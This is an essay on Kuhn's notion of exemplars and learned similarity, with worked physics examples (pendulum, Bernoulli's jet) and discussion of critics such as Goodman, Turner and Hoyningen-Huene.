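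Instruments and techniques are harder to place in the matrix. Kuhn's definition of the matrix mentions techniques, and Schindler, in *Normal Science*, includes instruments, experimental practices and skills in his summary of what a paradigm contains. Yet none of the four components is called "instruments" or "techniques". This matters for any field whose members share more tools than laws, as may be the case in machine learning and AI alignment. Kuhn does count some instruments among the exemplars. He says that physics students all learn the calorimeter and the Wheatstone bridge, along with problems such as the inclined plane. Counting instruments as exemplars makes sense if learning to use an instrument is like learning from a solved problem.

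It works less well for the commitments to instruments that Kuhn had described in 1962. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both tested the gas we now call oxygen with a standard procedure for measuring the "goodness" of air. They mixed it with a fixed proportion of nitric oxide over water and measured how much gas was left. The result was close to that for ordinary air, and they identified the gas accordingly. Priestley tried other proportions only much later, and with four times as much nitric oxide almost no gas remained. Kuhn says that by relying on the usual test, they had in effect assumed that no gas could behave as oxygen does.

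One could call the test an exemplar, since chemists had learned it from earlier successes. But the assumption that misled Priestley and Lavoisier is closer to a model in that it was an expectation about which gases exist, though nobody had stated it or drawn an analogy. Kuhn could have kept "instrumental commitments" as a separate component. He had in effect done so in his 1962 chapter on puzzle-solving, where he listed them between scientific laws and metaphysical beliefs.

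## Exemplars: how a solved problem teaches the use of a law

Physics students often report that they have read a chapter, understood all of it, and still can't do the problems at the end. Kuhn, who had been such a student himself, thought that they almost always get stuck setting up the equations, because they don't see how the words and examples in the chapter apply to the problem. They usually get unstuck when they notice, with or without a teacher's help, that the new problem is like one they have already solved, which leaves only the algebra to do.

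Kuhn took this as a clue to what exemplars do. Students first meet exemplars in laboratories, in examinations and at the ends of textbook chapters. In the *Postscript*, Kuhn also includes some of the solutions that researchers later read in journals. He argued that a beginner learns about nature by doing problems, and that without them the laws she has memorised would have little empirical content. Philosophers of science had mostly ignored the problems that students do. They assumed that scientific knowledge consists of theories and rules for applying them, so a student who does problems is only practising what she already knows. Kuhn agreed that this may be true of someone who has already done a great many problems.

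The example of the stuck student doesn't prove Kuhn right. She may have understood the chapter less well than she thought. Or, as the older view would predict, she may know the rules but need practice in noticing when they apply. Kuhn's better argument starts from what she has to write down.

### One law, many equations

Newton's second law, f = ma, looks like a formula into which one puts numbers. Kuhn calls it a law-sketch, a template whose exact form changes from problem to problem. For a body in free fall it becomes

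mg = m d²s/dt²

Here m is the body's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (about 9.8 metres per second per second near the ground), s is the distance fallen and t is time. The second derivative, d²s/dt², is the acceleration. The only force is the body's weight, mg.

For a simple pendulum, a small bob on a string of length l, the law becomes

mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt²

where θ is the angle between the string and the vertical. The string keeps the bob on an arc, so only the part of the weight that points along the arc, mg sin θ, changes its speed. The acceleration along the arc is l d²θ/dt², and the minus sign is there because the weight pulls the bob back towards its lowest point.

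Two bodies that oscillate while joined by a spring need an equation each. The first is

m₁ d²s₁/dt² + k₁s₁ = k₂(s₂ − s₁ + d)

The first body has mass m₁, and s₁ and s₂ are the displacements of the two bodies. A spring of stiffness k₁ connects the first body to a fixed support, and a spring of stiffness k₂ connects it to the second. Kuhn doesn't define d, but the equation makes sense if d is the amount by which the middle spring is already stretched when both displacements are zero. The equation no longer has force on one side and mass times acceleration on the other, because the term for one spring's pull has moved to the acceleration side. Kuhn says the resemblance to f = ma is even harder to see for a gyroscope.

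### Choosing the right form

A student cannot get the equation for a pendulum from f = ma by algebra alone, but having already solved the inclined plane can help her. She knows that gravity pulls a block along a frictionless slope of angle θ with a force of mg sin θ. The arc of a pendulum is like a slope that becomes gentler as the bob descends, and when the string makes an angle θ with the vertical, the arc slopes at θ too. Once she sees this, she can use mg sin θ as the force in the pendulum equation.

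Kuhn argued that even if f = ma were shorthand for a long list of special equations, memorising the list would not be enough. The student would still need to know which equation fits which problem, and that is itself knowledge about the world. Nor could any list be long enough, because physicists can often agree on the right equation for a problem that none of them has seen before. They do this before they have any directly relevant experimental evidence, and although experiments sometimes prove them wrong, they are right remarkably often. Kuhn concluded that empirical content enters a theory both from the bottom, through observations that give meaning to its terms, and from the top, when a physicist decides which version of the law to write.

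All three equations follow from one rule, given the laws for weight and springs: find every force on the body, add them up, and set the total equal to mass times acceleration. This makes the changes of form look less mysterious than Kuhn suggests. But the student got stuck on finding the forces. To follow the rule, she has to treat the bob as a point, treat the string as weightless and leave out the air, and she can't learn from the rule that these simplifications are allowed.

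She also has to learn how much error to tolerate. Bloor (2016), in *The Pendulum as a Social Institution*, points out that for a physicist, knowing what a pendulum is includes knowing the accepted approximations. For small swings, physicists replace sin θ by θ, which gives a period of 2π√(l/g), or about two seconds for a string one metre long. At 10 degrees the replacement is off by about half a per cent, and the equation doesn't determine whether that matters. In a 1961 paper that Bloor discusses, Kuhn suggested that students learn how much error is acceptable from textbook tables that set predictions beside measurements. His made-up table has 1.414 next to 1.418, and 1.732 next to 1.725. A textbook author who prints such numbers in support of an accepted theory shows students what the profession counts as reasonable agreement.

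### From an inclined plane to a jet of water

Kuhn thought that researchers also solve new problems by modelling them on old ones. His main example is a series of three solutions, by Galileo, Christiaan Huygens and Daniel Bernoulli.

Galileo found that, ignoring friction, a ball rolling down one slope and up another returns to its starting height, however steep the second slope is. He learned to see the ball as like a pendulum whose bob is a single heavy point, which also climbs back to its starting height. In both cases the speed gained on the way down is just enough to carry the body back up. In modern notation, a point that falls or swings through a height h reaches a speed of √(2gh), and a point moving at speed v can rise by v²/2g.

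Huygens wanted to find the simple pendulum that keeps time with a real one, whose weight is spread along its length. If each part of the real pendulum could swing separately, those near the pivot would swing faster than the whole and those far from it more slowly. He imagined the body as many of Galileo's point pendulums, with the bonds between them vanishing at some moment in the swing. Each point then rises as far as its own speed will take it. Some end higher than they started and others lower, but their common centre of gravity rises exactly as far as it had fallen while they were joined.

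We can apply this to a thin, uniform rod of length L that hangs from one end. The rod is released at an angle α from the vertical and is turning at an angular speed ω when it reaches the vertical. A piece at a distance r from the pivot then moves at ωr, so it could rise by (ωr)²/2g, and the average of this along the rod is ω²L²/6g. The centre of gravity, halfway along, has fallen by (L/2)(1 − cos α). Setting the two equal gives ω² = 3g(1 − cos α)/L. For a simple pendulum of length l, Galileo's result gives ω² = 2g(1 − cos α)/l. The two agree when l = 2L/3, so a rod 1.5 metres long swings in time with a bob on a one-metre string. Huygens applied Galileo's relation between speed and height to each part, and gave the centre of gravity the role that the single point had played.

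Bernoulli then saw how water running out of a hole in a tank resembles Huygens's pendulum, with the drops corresponding to the parts of the rod. He compared how far the centre of gravity of all the water falls in a very short time with how far it would rise if every drop then went straight up as high as its speed allowed. Eighteenth-century writers stated the underlying principle as "Actual descent equals potential ascent".

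Suppose a wide tank holds 1,000 kilograms of water, the hole is 1.25 metres below the surface, and one kilogram runs out. The effect is the same as if that kilogram had moved from the surface to the hole, so the centre of gravity of all the water falls by a thousandth of 1.25 metres, or 1.25 millimetres. This is the actual descent. The water still in the tank hardly moves, so only the kilogram in the jet could rise, by v²/2g, which would raise the common centre of gravity by a thousandth of that. This is the potential ascent. Setting the two equal, the thousandths cancel, and

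v²/2g = h, so v = √(2gh)

With h = 1.25 metres, v is about 4.9 metres per second, the speed of a stone dropped from the surface to the hole. Bernoulli took from Huygens the method of releasing the parts and comparing centres of gravity, and applied it to a fluid, whose parts were never rigidly joined.

Kuhn calls this speed "long-sought", which is a little misleading. Evangelista Torricelli had proposed the same value in 1644, almost a century before Bernoulli's *Hydrodynamica* (1738), by comparing the jet to a falling body. Bernoulli added a derivation, which also works when the tank is so narrow that the motion of the water inside matters. The correction doesn't weaken Kuhn's argument, because Torricelli also got his answer by seeing one situation as like another.

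All three solutions use the same law, and Kuhn argues that people learned almost nothing from its wording alone. Someone who had never seen the problems would know what "descent" and "ascent" mean but not what to measure in a tank of water. Examples matter for students today as well as for the people who discovered the result. A modern student can get it in one line by setting the kinetic energy, ½mv², equal to the energy lost in falling, mgh, but only because somebody has shown her, with other examples, which energies to count.

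### Why rules would not do the same job

Many philosophers at the time thought instead that scientists connect symbols such as f and m with the world through correspondence rules, which are explicit rules that tie a theoretical term to observation or measurement. Such a rule might define the term by a measuring procedure, or give necessary and sufficient conditions for using it. Kuhn accepted that every scientific group has some such rules, but doubted that any group has nearly enough.

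Kuhn thought a philosopher could write a set of rules that accounts for everything a group has done, and could probably do so in more than one way. But sets of rules that give the same answers to every past problem may give different answers to the next one, as the two definitions of resistance did once the experimenter raised the voltage. Sets that differ in this way reconstruct slightly different theories, and the group may not hold any of them.

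The same thing can happen in mechanics. Suppose a group has solved only free fall, the frictionless inclined plane and the simple pendulum. The group could find the force along a body's path by multiplying the body's weight by the sine of the path's angle of slope, or by adding up the parts of all the forces on the body that point along the path. Both rules work for all three problems. But if the group moves on to two bodies joined by springs on a level table, the first rule gives zero force, while the second gives the pull of the springs.

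Kuhn also appeals to how scientists behave. Their textbooks contain very few correspondence rules. When a philosopher asks them for some, they tend to say such rules are irrelevant. The rules they do produce differ from one scientist to another and may all be defective. Kuhn admits this doesn't prove that no adequate set exists.

The argument is also a problem for his own account. A student who had done only those three problems could also go on in either way, so examples leave the next case as open as rules do. If physicists nevertheless agree about that case, something besides the examples must make them agree. Kuhn thinks it is a sense of likeness that they acquire in training. Bloor puts more weight on correction, first by teachers and later by other members of the community. Both may well be right, but then the whole training takes the place of rules, and the solved problems are only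 part of it.

### Paradigm cases in a formal theory

In the 1970s, Joseph Sneed and Wolfgang Stegmüller gave exemplars a place in structuralism, a formal account of scientific theories. Stegmüller's *A Combined Approach to the Dynamics of Theories* (1978) first sets out the simplest version, in which a theory is a pair ⟨K, I⟩, and then refines it. K is the mathematical core, and I is the set of intended applications, the systems to which physicists mean to apply the theory.

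The core has four parts, K = ⟨Mp, Mpp, M, C⟩. In Newtonian mechanics, Mp contains every system that one can describe in terms of particles, a stretch of time, positions, masses and forces, whether or not it obeys f = ma. M contains only the systems that obey it. Mpp contains the systems in Mp with mass and force removed, leaving only a description of how the particles move. Mass and force are removed because, according to Sneed, every method of measuring them presupposes that mechanics already holds in some application. C contains constraints that link one application to another. For example, a body must have the same mass in every problem in which it appears.

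The law f = ma rules out no motion of a single particle considered on its own, because one can always choose a mass, multiply it by the acceleration and call the result the force. The constraints stop physicists from choosing a new mass for each problem, but physicists also need special laws to fix the forces. Stegmüller's example of a special law is Hooke's law for springs, which holds in only some applications of mechanics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on structuralism in physics uses gravity. If all the forces on a body are gravitational and calculated from Newton's inverse-square law, and the mass in f = ma equals the body's gravitational mass, then whether f = ma is true becomes a question of fact. This supports Kuhn's claim that the law has little empirical content without its applications, and makes the claim more precise.

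Exemplars belong to I. Stegmüller treats I as open, whereas logicians usually treat a theory's domain as complete from the start. One can list only part of I, the paradigmatic applications he calls I₀, and the rest grows as the theory develops. In mechanics, I₀ might contain falling bodies, pendulums and planetary orbits. He says one must look at the examples and exercises in a physicist's book to find out which applications the physicist has in mind. Exemplars are therefore part of the theory itself, and someone who knew only K would know some mathematics but no mechanics.

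In *Theory-Change as Structure-Change* (Kuhn, 1977), a set of comments first published in 1976, Kuhn admitted that he was still struggling with set theory but embraced Stegmüller's two main conclusions "with enthusiasm". He agreed that the formalism opened new areas to philosophers, and that its first results looked remarkably like the account he had drawn from the reports of historians.

Later writers have been more wary. Ibarra and Mormann, in *Appropriating Kuhn's Philosophical Legacy*, discuss structuralism as one of three attempts by philosophers to take over Kuhn's ideas. Lydia Patton, in a chapter of *The Kuhnian Image of Science* (Mizrahi, 2018), thinks it a shame that Kuhn's work was "Sneedified", because she finds *Structure* fresh for its attention to what scientists do. She also notes that Kuhn approved only of the way Sneed and Stegmüller reconstruct the hierarchy of theoretical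 terms within a theory. Her complaint has some force here, because recording that I grows out of I₀ does not explain how a physicist recognises that a vibrating string belongs in I, which is the skill that the stuck student lacks.

### How exemplars divide specialties

All physicists start with the same exemplars and later learn different ones. Solid-state physicists and field theorists both use the Schrödinger equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, but Kuhn says that they share only its more elementary applications. The equation is another law-sketch. To use it, a physicist must first write in the energies of the particular system. All students do this for simple cases such as the hydrogen atom. Later the solid-state physicist learns to do it for electrons in the regular lattice of a crystal, and the field theorist for fields in which particles can appear and disappear. Most of this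 difference would not appear in a list of the formulas that each group accepts. Kuhn therefore thought that exemplars, more than any other component of the matrix, account for the "community fine-structure of science".

The main text of *Structure* gives an example of this difference. An investigator asked a distinguished physicist and an eminent chemist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said yes, because it behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases. The physicist said no, because it has no molecular spectrum. Neither hesitated, and they presumably agreed on all the facts about helium, but according to Kuhn each was drawing on his own training and research.

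But boundaries of this kind are easy to cross. In 1961 Yoichiro Nambu and Giovanni Jona-Lasinio modelled their account of how particles get their mass on the theory of superconductivity, from solid-state physics. Like Bernoulli, they worked from an exemplar, but theirs came from another specialty. Two groups with different exemplars may be working separately only because nobody has yet noticed a similarity between their problems.

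Jed Buchwald, a historian who had been Kuhn's student and research assistant, applied the idea to optics in the early nineteenth century. In *Thomas Kuhn* (Buchwald, 2016), he argues that the deepest difference between wave theorists and their opponents was in how they treated light. The opponents treated it as a collection of separate rays that one can count, while wave theorists treated it as a surface that spreads through space and has a phase, a position in its cycle of vibration. The dispute is usually described as being about whether light is a stream of particles or a wave. In Buchwald's account, many of the opponents did believe in particles, but their optics didn't depend on that belief.

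In a standard problem about polarised light, a polarised beam meets a polariser turned through an angle θ. The fraction of the light that gets through is cos²θ, which is a quarter at 60 degrees. Someone who counts rays will say that a quarter of them pass, while a wave theorist will say that the amplitude of the wave falls by half and that the intensity is the square of the amplitude. Both use the same formula and get the correct answer, but they have learned different things from the problem, and only the wave theorist is ready for a case in which two beams interfere. Buchwald says that the prefaces of the period, written to persuade, almost never reveal such differences, so the historian has to follow the solutions step by step.

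This is good evidence that exemplars are useful to historians, but it is not an independent test, because Buchwald had learned from Kuhn to look for them. Still, his findings differed from what Kuhn had led him to expect. In *Structure*, Kuhn had described Thomas Young's wave theory as a response to a developing crisis in optics, but Buchwald found no crisis at the time. The version of ray optics that eventually competed with the wave theory emerged only after Young's work, when Étienne-Louis Malus discovered new effects of polarisation.

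If exemplars are this important, the way scientists train their students matters a great deal. Patton stresses that a book such as Newton's *Principia* could found a tradition because readers learned from it how to approach new problems as well as what Newton had proved. She concludes that historians should not assume that people with different training will notice the same problems, though she holds that such people can still understand one another. According to Buchwald, textbooks with problems at the ends of chapters first appeared in the eighteenth century, so Galileo and Huygens can't have learned from them. Kuhn's stuck student therefore belongs to a fairly recent kind of education, and earlier scientists must have picked up their exemplars from treatises, letters and teachers.

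Apprenticeship can still have the same effect. In Berlin in the late 1870s, Hermann von Helmholtz taught Heinrich Hertz his approach to problems in electrodynamics, and Hertz learned it so well that he solved a problem that had given Helmholtz trouble. Years later, when Hertz produced and detected electric waves in air, he at first took them for the kind that Helmholtz's approach allowed, and only later decided that they were not. Even then he kept a conception of electric charge that British followers of Maxwell found unacceptable.

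## Learned similarity and tacit knowledge

If a student can see a pendulum as like an inclined plane without using a rule, we should be able to explain how she learned to. Examples from physics seemed too complicated for this, so in "Second Thoughts on Paradigms" Kuhn described a small boy, Johnny, walking through a zoo with his father.

In Kuhn's example, Johnny can already recognise birds and pick out robins, but he doesn't know swans, geese or ducks. His father points to a bird and says it is a swan. Soon Johnny points to another and calls it a swan too, but his father tells him it is a goose. Johnny gets the next swan right, but his next "goose" is a duck, and his father corrects him again. After a few more rounds, Johnny can identify all three as well as his father can. His father might also have told him that all swans are white, but Kuhn leaves such sentences out to isolate learning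 by pointing and correction.

Kuhn's explanation depends on distinguishing stimuli from data. A stimulus is what reaches the senses, such as light entering the eye. A datum is the experience that results after extensive processing by the nervous system. The two don't match one to one. Infinitely many mixtures of wavelengths can produce the same colour, and the same drawing can look like a duck to one person and a rabbit to another. Training can change the experience a stimulus produces, so people can learn to tell apart colours or patterns that once looked the same to them. Kuhn thinks something like this happened to Johnny. At first his nervous system emphasised the differences between two swans as much as those between a swan and a goose. By the end of the afternoon it emphasised some features, such as the length and curve of the neck, and suppressed others, so that swans looked like one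 another and unlike the other birds.

Johnny has also learned something about the world. He knows that these birds come in three separate kinds with nothing in between, and that geese hiss and bite. Kuhn says that swans don't, though swans guarding a nest may. If Johnny sees a swan, he can tell you there must be water nearby, but he may be unable to tell you what a swan is.

The birds on the walk were Johnny's exemplars, and his father named them for him. Kuhn thought a botanist's herbarium, a collection of preserved plants, serves the same purpose for professionals. He doubted that people learn very much with so little help from general statements, and claimed only that this way of learning exists and that an account of science needs it.

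### A program that learns to group

Kuhn thought that a computer could easily model what happened to Johnny, and he was in the early stages of trying. His procedure goes like this:

1. The machine receives a stimulus, which is a string of n digits in a fixed order.
2. It applies a transformation to each digit, with a different transformation for each position in the string.
3. The n resulting numbers are the datum. They fix a point in an n-dimensional space, which Kuhn calls a quality space.
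4. The distance between two points measures how unlike the two data are. Kuhn allows the ordinary Euclidean distance or some other suitable measure.
5. A teacher tells the machine which stimuli belong together and which belong apart, and the machine adjusts its transformations until the points form matching clusters.

Kuhn gives no numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose each string has two digits, one for neck length and one for shade, where a high number means pale. Swan A is a white adult at (9, 9), swan B is a dark young bird at (8, 2), and C is a white goose at (5, 9). If the machine leaves the digits as they are, the distance from A to B is √(1² + 7²), or about 7.1, and the distance from A to C is 4.0, so the white swan is nearer to the goose than to the other swan.

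Suppose the machine now multiplies neck length by 2 and shade by 0.2. A moves to (18, 1.8), B to (16, 0.4) and C to (10, 1.8). The distance from A to B falls to about 2.4, and the distance from A to C rises to 8.0, so the two swans are close together and the goose is far away. The same scaling also works for a bird that the machine was not given before. A dark goose at (4, 2) was originally nearer to the dark swan (4.0) than to the white goose (7.1). After the scaling, it is 8.0 from the dark swan and 2.4 from the white goose.

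This kind of learning requires stimuli that some set of transformations can separate, and someone to supply the labels. Kuhn stresses that Johnny did not discover for himself that there were swans, geese and ducks; his father taught him. Later readers have compared the program with a neural network, but Kuhn reports no results from it, so in 1969 it showed at most that such learning was possible.

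### The question Kuhn refuses

Any two things are similar in some way, so when people call two things similar, we usually ask in what respect. Kuhn says we must not ask this about learned similarity. An answer would be a list of criteria, which would bring back correspondence rules and reduce solving problems to practice in applying those rules.

Kuhn compares the student to a child looking for animals hidden in a drawing of bushes. The child looks for shapes like those of animals she knows, and once she has found one, she continues to see it. She can then look for reasons why it resembles a rabbit, which is often worthwhile, but she didn't need them to see it. In the Postscript, Kuhn adds that brain activity could in principle explain the whole process, but he denies that such an explanation would supply criteria for the resemblance.

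This claim seems too strong for his own program. In the illustration, anyone who reads the two multipliers can say that the swans are alike mainly in neck length, which counts ten times as much as shade. Kuhn's claim that Johnny can sort the birds without knowing this is easier to defend. With hundreds of digits and more complex transformations, a full statement of the respects in which the birds are alike might be as long as the program itself, and nobody could teach it to a child or a physics student as a rule.

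### Boundaries and empty space

Kuhn next imagines that a philosopher replaces Johnny's sense of likeness with rules by drawing a boundary around each cluster of birds. In a simplified version that uses only neck length, the swans Johnny has seen so far might score between 8 and 9, and the geese between 4 and 5.

The philosopher might draw the boundaries tightly and call a bird a swan only if it scores from 8 to 9. Then a bird that scores 7.8 has no name, although Johnny would call it a swan at once. Or he might draw a single line at 6.5, so that every bird has a name. Johnny could then name a bird halfway between a swan and a goose, which he will almost certainly never see, but he would lose the knowledge that there are no such birds. The philosopher could repair this by adding a function that gives the likelihood of meeting a swan at each score, but Johnny's sense of likeness already gave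 him that information.

A compromise would be to call birds above 7.2 swans and birds below 5.8 geese, and leave the gap unnamed. This works for a while, but if Johnny meets a swan at 7.3, the next may well score 7.1, so the philosopher must move the swan boundary outwards in advance. He may also have to pull in the goose boundary to keep a reasonable gap between the two. Since each new bird may require such a change, Kuhn wonders whether Johnny was wise to let philosophers draw boundaries for him at all.

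The argument depends on there being gaps between families of things. Kuhn had already made this point in 1962, when he discussed Wittgenstein's remark that games share no single feature. If families merged into one another, he wrote, our success in naming them would be evidence that the members of each shared some characteristic. Because there are gaps between families, a rough resemblance is enough. He noted that Wittgenstein had said almost nothing about what the world must be like for naming by resemblance to work.

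Kuhn accepts that rules are sometimes useful. If Johnny met a continuous series of birds from geese to swans, he would have to divide them by definition. Astronomers did something similar in 2006. They had found bodies beyond Neptune about as large as Pluto, could no longer rely on a shared sense of what a planet was, and voted on a definition. If Johnny had independent reasons to trust colour, the rule that all swans are white might save him time and would let him draw logical conclusions, though it would mislead him in Australia, where there are black swans.

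In a footnote to the Postscript, Kuhn applies the argument to things nobody can see. If a theory contains nothing else like an electric current, physicists need only a few criteria to identify currents, and may use different ones in different cases. He also draws a conclusion he thinks may be more important. If physicists had necessary and sufficient conditions for calling something a current, they could replace the word with those conditions wherever it occurred, and the theory would no longer need currents. Without such conditions they cannot remove the word, so the theory requires currents to exist. This is a claim about what accepting a theory commits people to. It doesn't make the theory true, since chemists who believed in phlogiston may have had no strict definition of it either.

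### What Kuhn took from Polanyi

The phrase "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher and published *Personal Knowledge* in 1958. He used it for knowledge that people acquire through practice and cannot put into words. Kuhn praised him in a footnote to *Structure* for developing a very similar theme to his own, and in the Postscript he borrowed the phrase to describe what students learn by doing science.

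Jacobs, in *Michael Polanyi and Thomas Kuhn*, suspects that Kuhn owed Polanyi a good deal more than he acknowledged. From 1951 to 1956 Kuhn taught in a Harvard course that included some of Polanyi's writings, and in 1958 he heard Polanyi lecture. At a conference in 1961 he presented Polanyi's work as the fullest discussion of something he had noticed independently, and he left Polanyi out of the long list of thanks in the preface to *Structure*. Kuhn did not call him an influence until an interview in 1995. He also recalled glancing at *Personal Knowledge* while writing his own book and deciding not to read it, because it would force him to start again from first principles. Jacobs finds this hard to reconcile with the footnote, which cites two chapters of *Personal Knowledge*.

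The evidence that Kuhn borrowed the idea from Polanyi is circumstantial, and Kuhn's unpublished drafts on consensus suggest that he reached it through his own work. But he had read Polanyi by the early 1950s, so the subject can hardly have been new to him.

Polanyi and Kuhn also put tacit knowledge to different uses. According to Jacobs, Polanyi's scientist relies on personal knowledge to make the risky choice of a problem, and needs boldness to solve it. Kuhn's normal scientist takes up a puzzle that the paradigm supplies. This difference matters for Kuhn's defence because his critics thought he had made science rest on private intuitions that nobody could analyse.

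Kuhn had two answers. First, what people call intuitions here are the "tested and shared possessions of the members of a successful group", which a novice acquires by training. Second, they can be analyzed, as he hoped his computer program would show. He said he opposed only systems that consist of rules.

Kuhn admitted that "knowledge" might be the wrong word for something that its holders cannot express. He used it because what Johnny acquired has other marks of knowledge. People pass it on through education, it has proved more effective than its historical rivals in the group's present environment, and the group can change it through more education or after discovering that it doesn't fit the world. In many places, a group that could not tell wolves from dogs would not survive, and nuclear physicists who could not recognise the track of an alpha particle would not survive as scientists.

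I think this justifies the word "knowledge" in cases like those, where mistakes have serious consequences and soon become obvious. The argument is less convincing where a group's own judgment is the main test of success. Schools of art criticism also train their members to see in particular ways and pass this training on, but their survival is weak evidence that they have noticed anything real.

### Perceiving and interpreting

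Kuhn rejects the idea, which he traces to Descartes, that Johnny follows rules too quickly to be aware of them. He argues that someone applying a rule could instead disobey or misapply it. Johnny has no such choice when he looks at a swan and sees a swan, and the process may be no more under his control than his heartbeat.

Kuhn says that interpretation, which involves choice, begins where perception ends. In his example, a person sees his mother going into a shop when he thought she was at home. Then he thinks, "That wasn't mother, for she has red hair!" He has noticed something odd in what he saw and is using a criterion to reconsider it. A person who can see only the tail feathers of a feeding waterfowl also has to compare and decide.

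How much a person sees directly, and how much they must infer, depends on training. In a cloud chamber, charged particles leave trails of droplets in a vapour. A layman sees droplets and needs a long argument, or an expert, to conclude anything about electrons. A physicist sees the tracks of electrons and alpha particles, and needs only a short inference to get from the tracks to the particles themselves. With an ammeter, which measures current, both may see the needle in the same position. To interpret it, the physicist only has to check which scale to read, while the layman would have to trace the wires and experiment with batteries and magnets.

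Kuhn meant what he said about sensation literally, as a hypothesis about vision that experiments could test, though probably not directly. He conceded that talk of "seeing" currents or fields was partly a metaphor, one that was hardly enough to support his claims and that he would eventually have to replace.

The comparison between Johnny and the physics student is weakest on this point. Johnny cannot help seeing a swan, but a student may spend an hour trying different ways of looking at a pendulum, and can choose the wrong one. Kuhn's own test for interpretation is whether a person has alternatives, and by that test much of what the student does is interpretation. Huygens must have deliberated too when he imagined a swinging body as a collection of separate points. Kuhn could answer that people often see the likeness suddenly at the end of such a search, and that an experienced physicist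 sees it at once. That may be so, but it doesn't settle how much of the search depends on rules.

### Whether similarity explains anything

The philosopher Nelson Goodman attacked the whole notion of similarity in his 1970 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", translated into French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020). He discussed pictures, metaphor and prediction, among other things, but his arguments also apply to Kuhn's swan example.

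If two things are similar whenever they share a property, then everything is similar to everything, because any two things share some property. Counting shared properties doesn't make some pairs more similar than others either, if a property is a class of things and any collection of things is a class, as Goodman holds. In a universe of three objects, any two belong together to exactly two classes, the class of just those two and the class of all three. In a universe of n objects, every pair belongs together to 2ⁿ⁻² classes, so two swans have exactly as many properties in common as a swan and an umbrella.

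One can avoid this problem by counting only the important properties, but which properties are important depends on the situation. At an airport check-in, a bystander may notice the colour and shape of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and the passenger cares about where it is going. And if we specify the property, calling two things similar adds nothing, because saying that they are similar in both being red means only that both are red.

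Kuhn could agree with almost all of this, and the last point is his own reason for refusing to say in what respect things are similar. He would add that Johnny's training settles which differences count. Goodman himself compares similarity to motion, which makes sense once we have fixed a frame of reference, even tacitly. A scientific education might fix the frame for similarity. But on this reply, the similarity Johnny sees is explained mostly by the labels and corrections he was given. The swans came to look alike because his father grouped them together, so their likeness can't also justify the grouping. To justify it, Kuhn has to rely on the community's success in using it.

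In 1985 the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made a related objection to theories of concepts. They noted that plums and lawnmowers share any number of properties, such as weighing less than 10,000 kilograms, and concluded that similarity is too flexible to explain why a concept holds together. People also need some theory of the world to judge which properties matter. For example, we may decide that a guest who jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed is drunk, though few people's concept of a drunk person includes jumping into pools. Medin and other colleagues later found that people may not settle which properties matter until they are comparing two things.

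Similarity that depends on the task is harder for Kuhn's program to accommodate, because once it has learned its transformations it uses the same ones for every comparison. A physicist treats a pendulum as like an inclined plane when she wants the force along its path, and as like a weight on a spring when she wants the period of a small swing. The program's use of distance has a narrower problem. A distance is the same in both directions, but Amos Tversky reported in 1977 that people typically judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Later geometrical models deal with both problems by letting the weight of each dimension vary with the context.

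The Postscript contains the beginnings of a better answer to Medin. Kuhn says there that the student learns from a law-sketch such as f = ma "what similarities to look for", which gives theory the role that Murphy and Medin wanted for it. In physics, then, the student learns theory and the sense of likeness together, whereas in Johnny's case the sense of likeness seemed to come before all theory.

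### Whether everyone learns the same thing

Kuhn argued that the members of a group must process stimuli in much the same way, because otherwise it would be hard to explain how they communicate so easily. Turner, a philosopher of social science, rejects this kind of inference in *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994). He criticizes the idea that a practice is a tacit understanding shared by a whole group, and he counts paradigms among the many versions of this idea. He argues that such an understanding has no plausible way to pass from one person to another. A learner encounters only other people's performances and their corrections of her own. She may form habits that lead her to perform as they do, but nothing guarantees that what is in her head is the same as what is in theirs. If it isn't the same, the group's members have only individual habits, not a shared understanding.

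To illustrate the objection with Kuhn's program, suppose two pupils learn from swan A, swan B and goose C. The first uses the transformations from before. The second also doubles neck length, but turns shades 2 and 9 into 0 and every other shade into 20. Both pupils put the swans close together, 2.4 apart for the first and 2.0 for the second, and both put the goose 8.0 from swan A. Their teacher cannot tell the pupils apart. But when they see a new swan of medium shade, at (8, 5), the first pupil puts it only 0.6 from swan B, while the second puts it 20 away.

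Shared biology and continued correction make hidden differences between pupils less likely, but they don't rule them out in cases that nobody has met yet, which is where Kuhn most needs agreement. Kuhn says that people share the same general neural apparatus, however differently education has programmed it. People also don't see very dark and very pale birds as alike while seeing medium ones as different, so one could object that nobody would learn the second way. Even if someone did, correction continues after the first lesson, and the second pupil's teacher would soon correct her about the new swan.

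*Prolegomena to a Polanyian Theory of Practice* (1998) argues from a Polanyian position that Turner's alternative is needlessly atomistic because it relies on individual habits alone to explain practices. The objection has some force, since Johnny's habits are his own, but he would not have them if his father had not corrected him by a standard that other people also used. Turner's position may allow for this. An interview by Shove, Baeriswyl and Turner presents him as interested in how habit and tacit knowledge help people share practices, but unwilling to treat practices as things that exist in their own right.

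One could test how far the sameness goes by giving an unfamiliar problem to physicists who trained in different places and comparing the equations they write down before talking to one another. Kuhn was confident that they would often agree, but he cited no such test. Even if they did agree, different habits might have led them to the same equation. If so, Kuhn could keep his account of puzzle-solving, since a group can work together as long as its members' judgments match. But he would have to give up the stronger idea that each member has a copy of a single body of tacit knowledge.

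## Hoyningen-Huene's reading: similarity relations and the scientist's world

Turner's objection is weaker if people can sort things into the same groups using different features. Paul Hoyningen-Huene, a philosopher who spent a year with Kuhn at MIT, bases much of his reading of Kuhn on this idea. His *Reconstructing Scientific Revolutions* (German 1989, English 1993) is a systematic account of Kuhn's philosophy. One chapter deals with how people acquire a "phenomenal world", the world as they experience and deal with it, through pointing, learned similarity relations and membership of a community.

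In *On Thomas Kuhn's Philosophical Significance*, Hoyningen-Huene (1998) illustrates this learning with his son Alexander. At about twenty months, on trips to kindergarten, Alexander learned the German words for "bus", "truck" and "tram" from his parents' corrections, much as Johnny learned his birds. At first he identified the vehicles by sight. A little later, in a garden with no view of the road, he heard a bus and called out "Bus! Bus!"

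Another child might go by sound from the start, and neither would notice the difference. The two must agree on which vehicles belong together and which belong apart. Hoyningen-Huene thinks the meaning of the words consists of these relations of similarity and dissimilarity, not of the features each speaker relies on. So nobody can learn "bus" entirely in isolation from other words, since knowing what a bus is includes not mistaking it for a tram.

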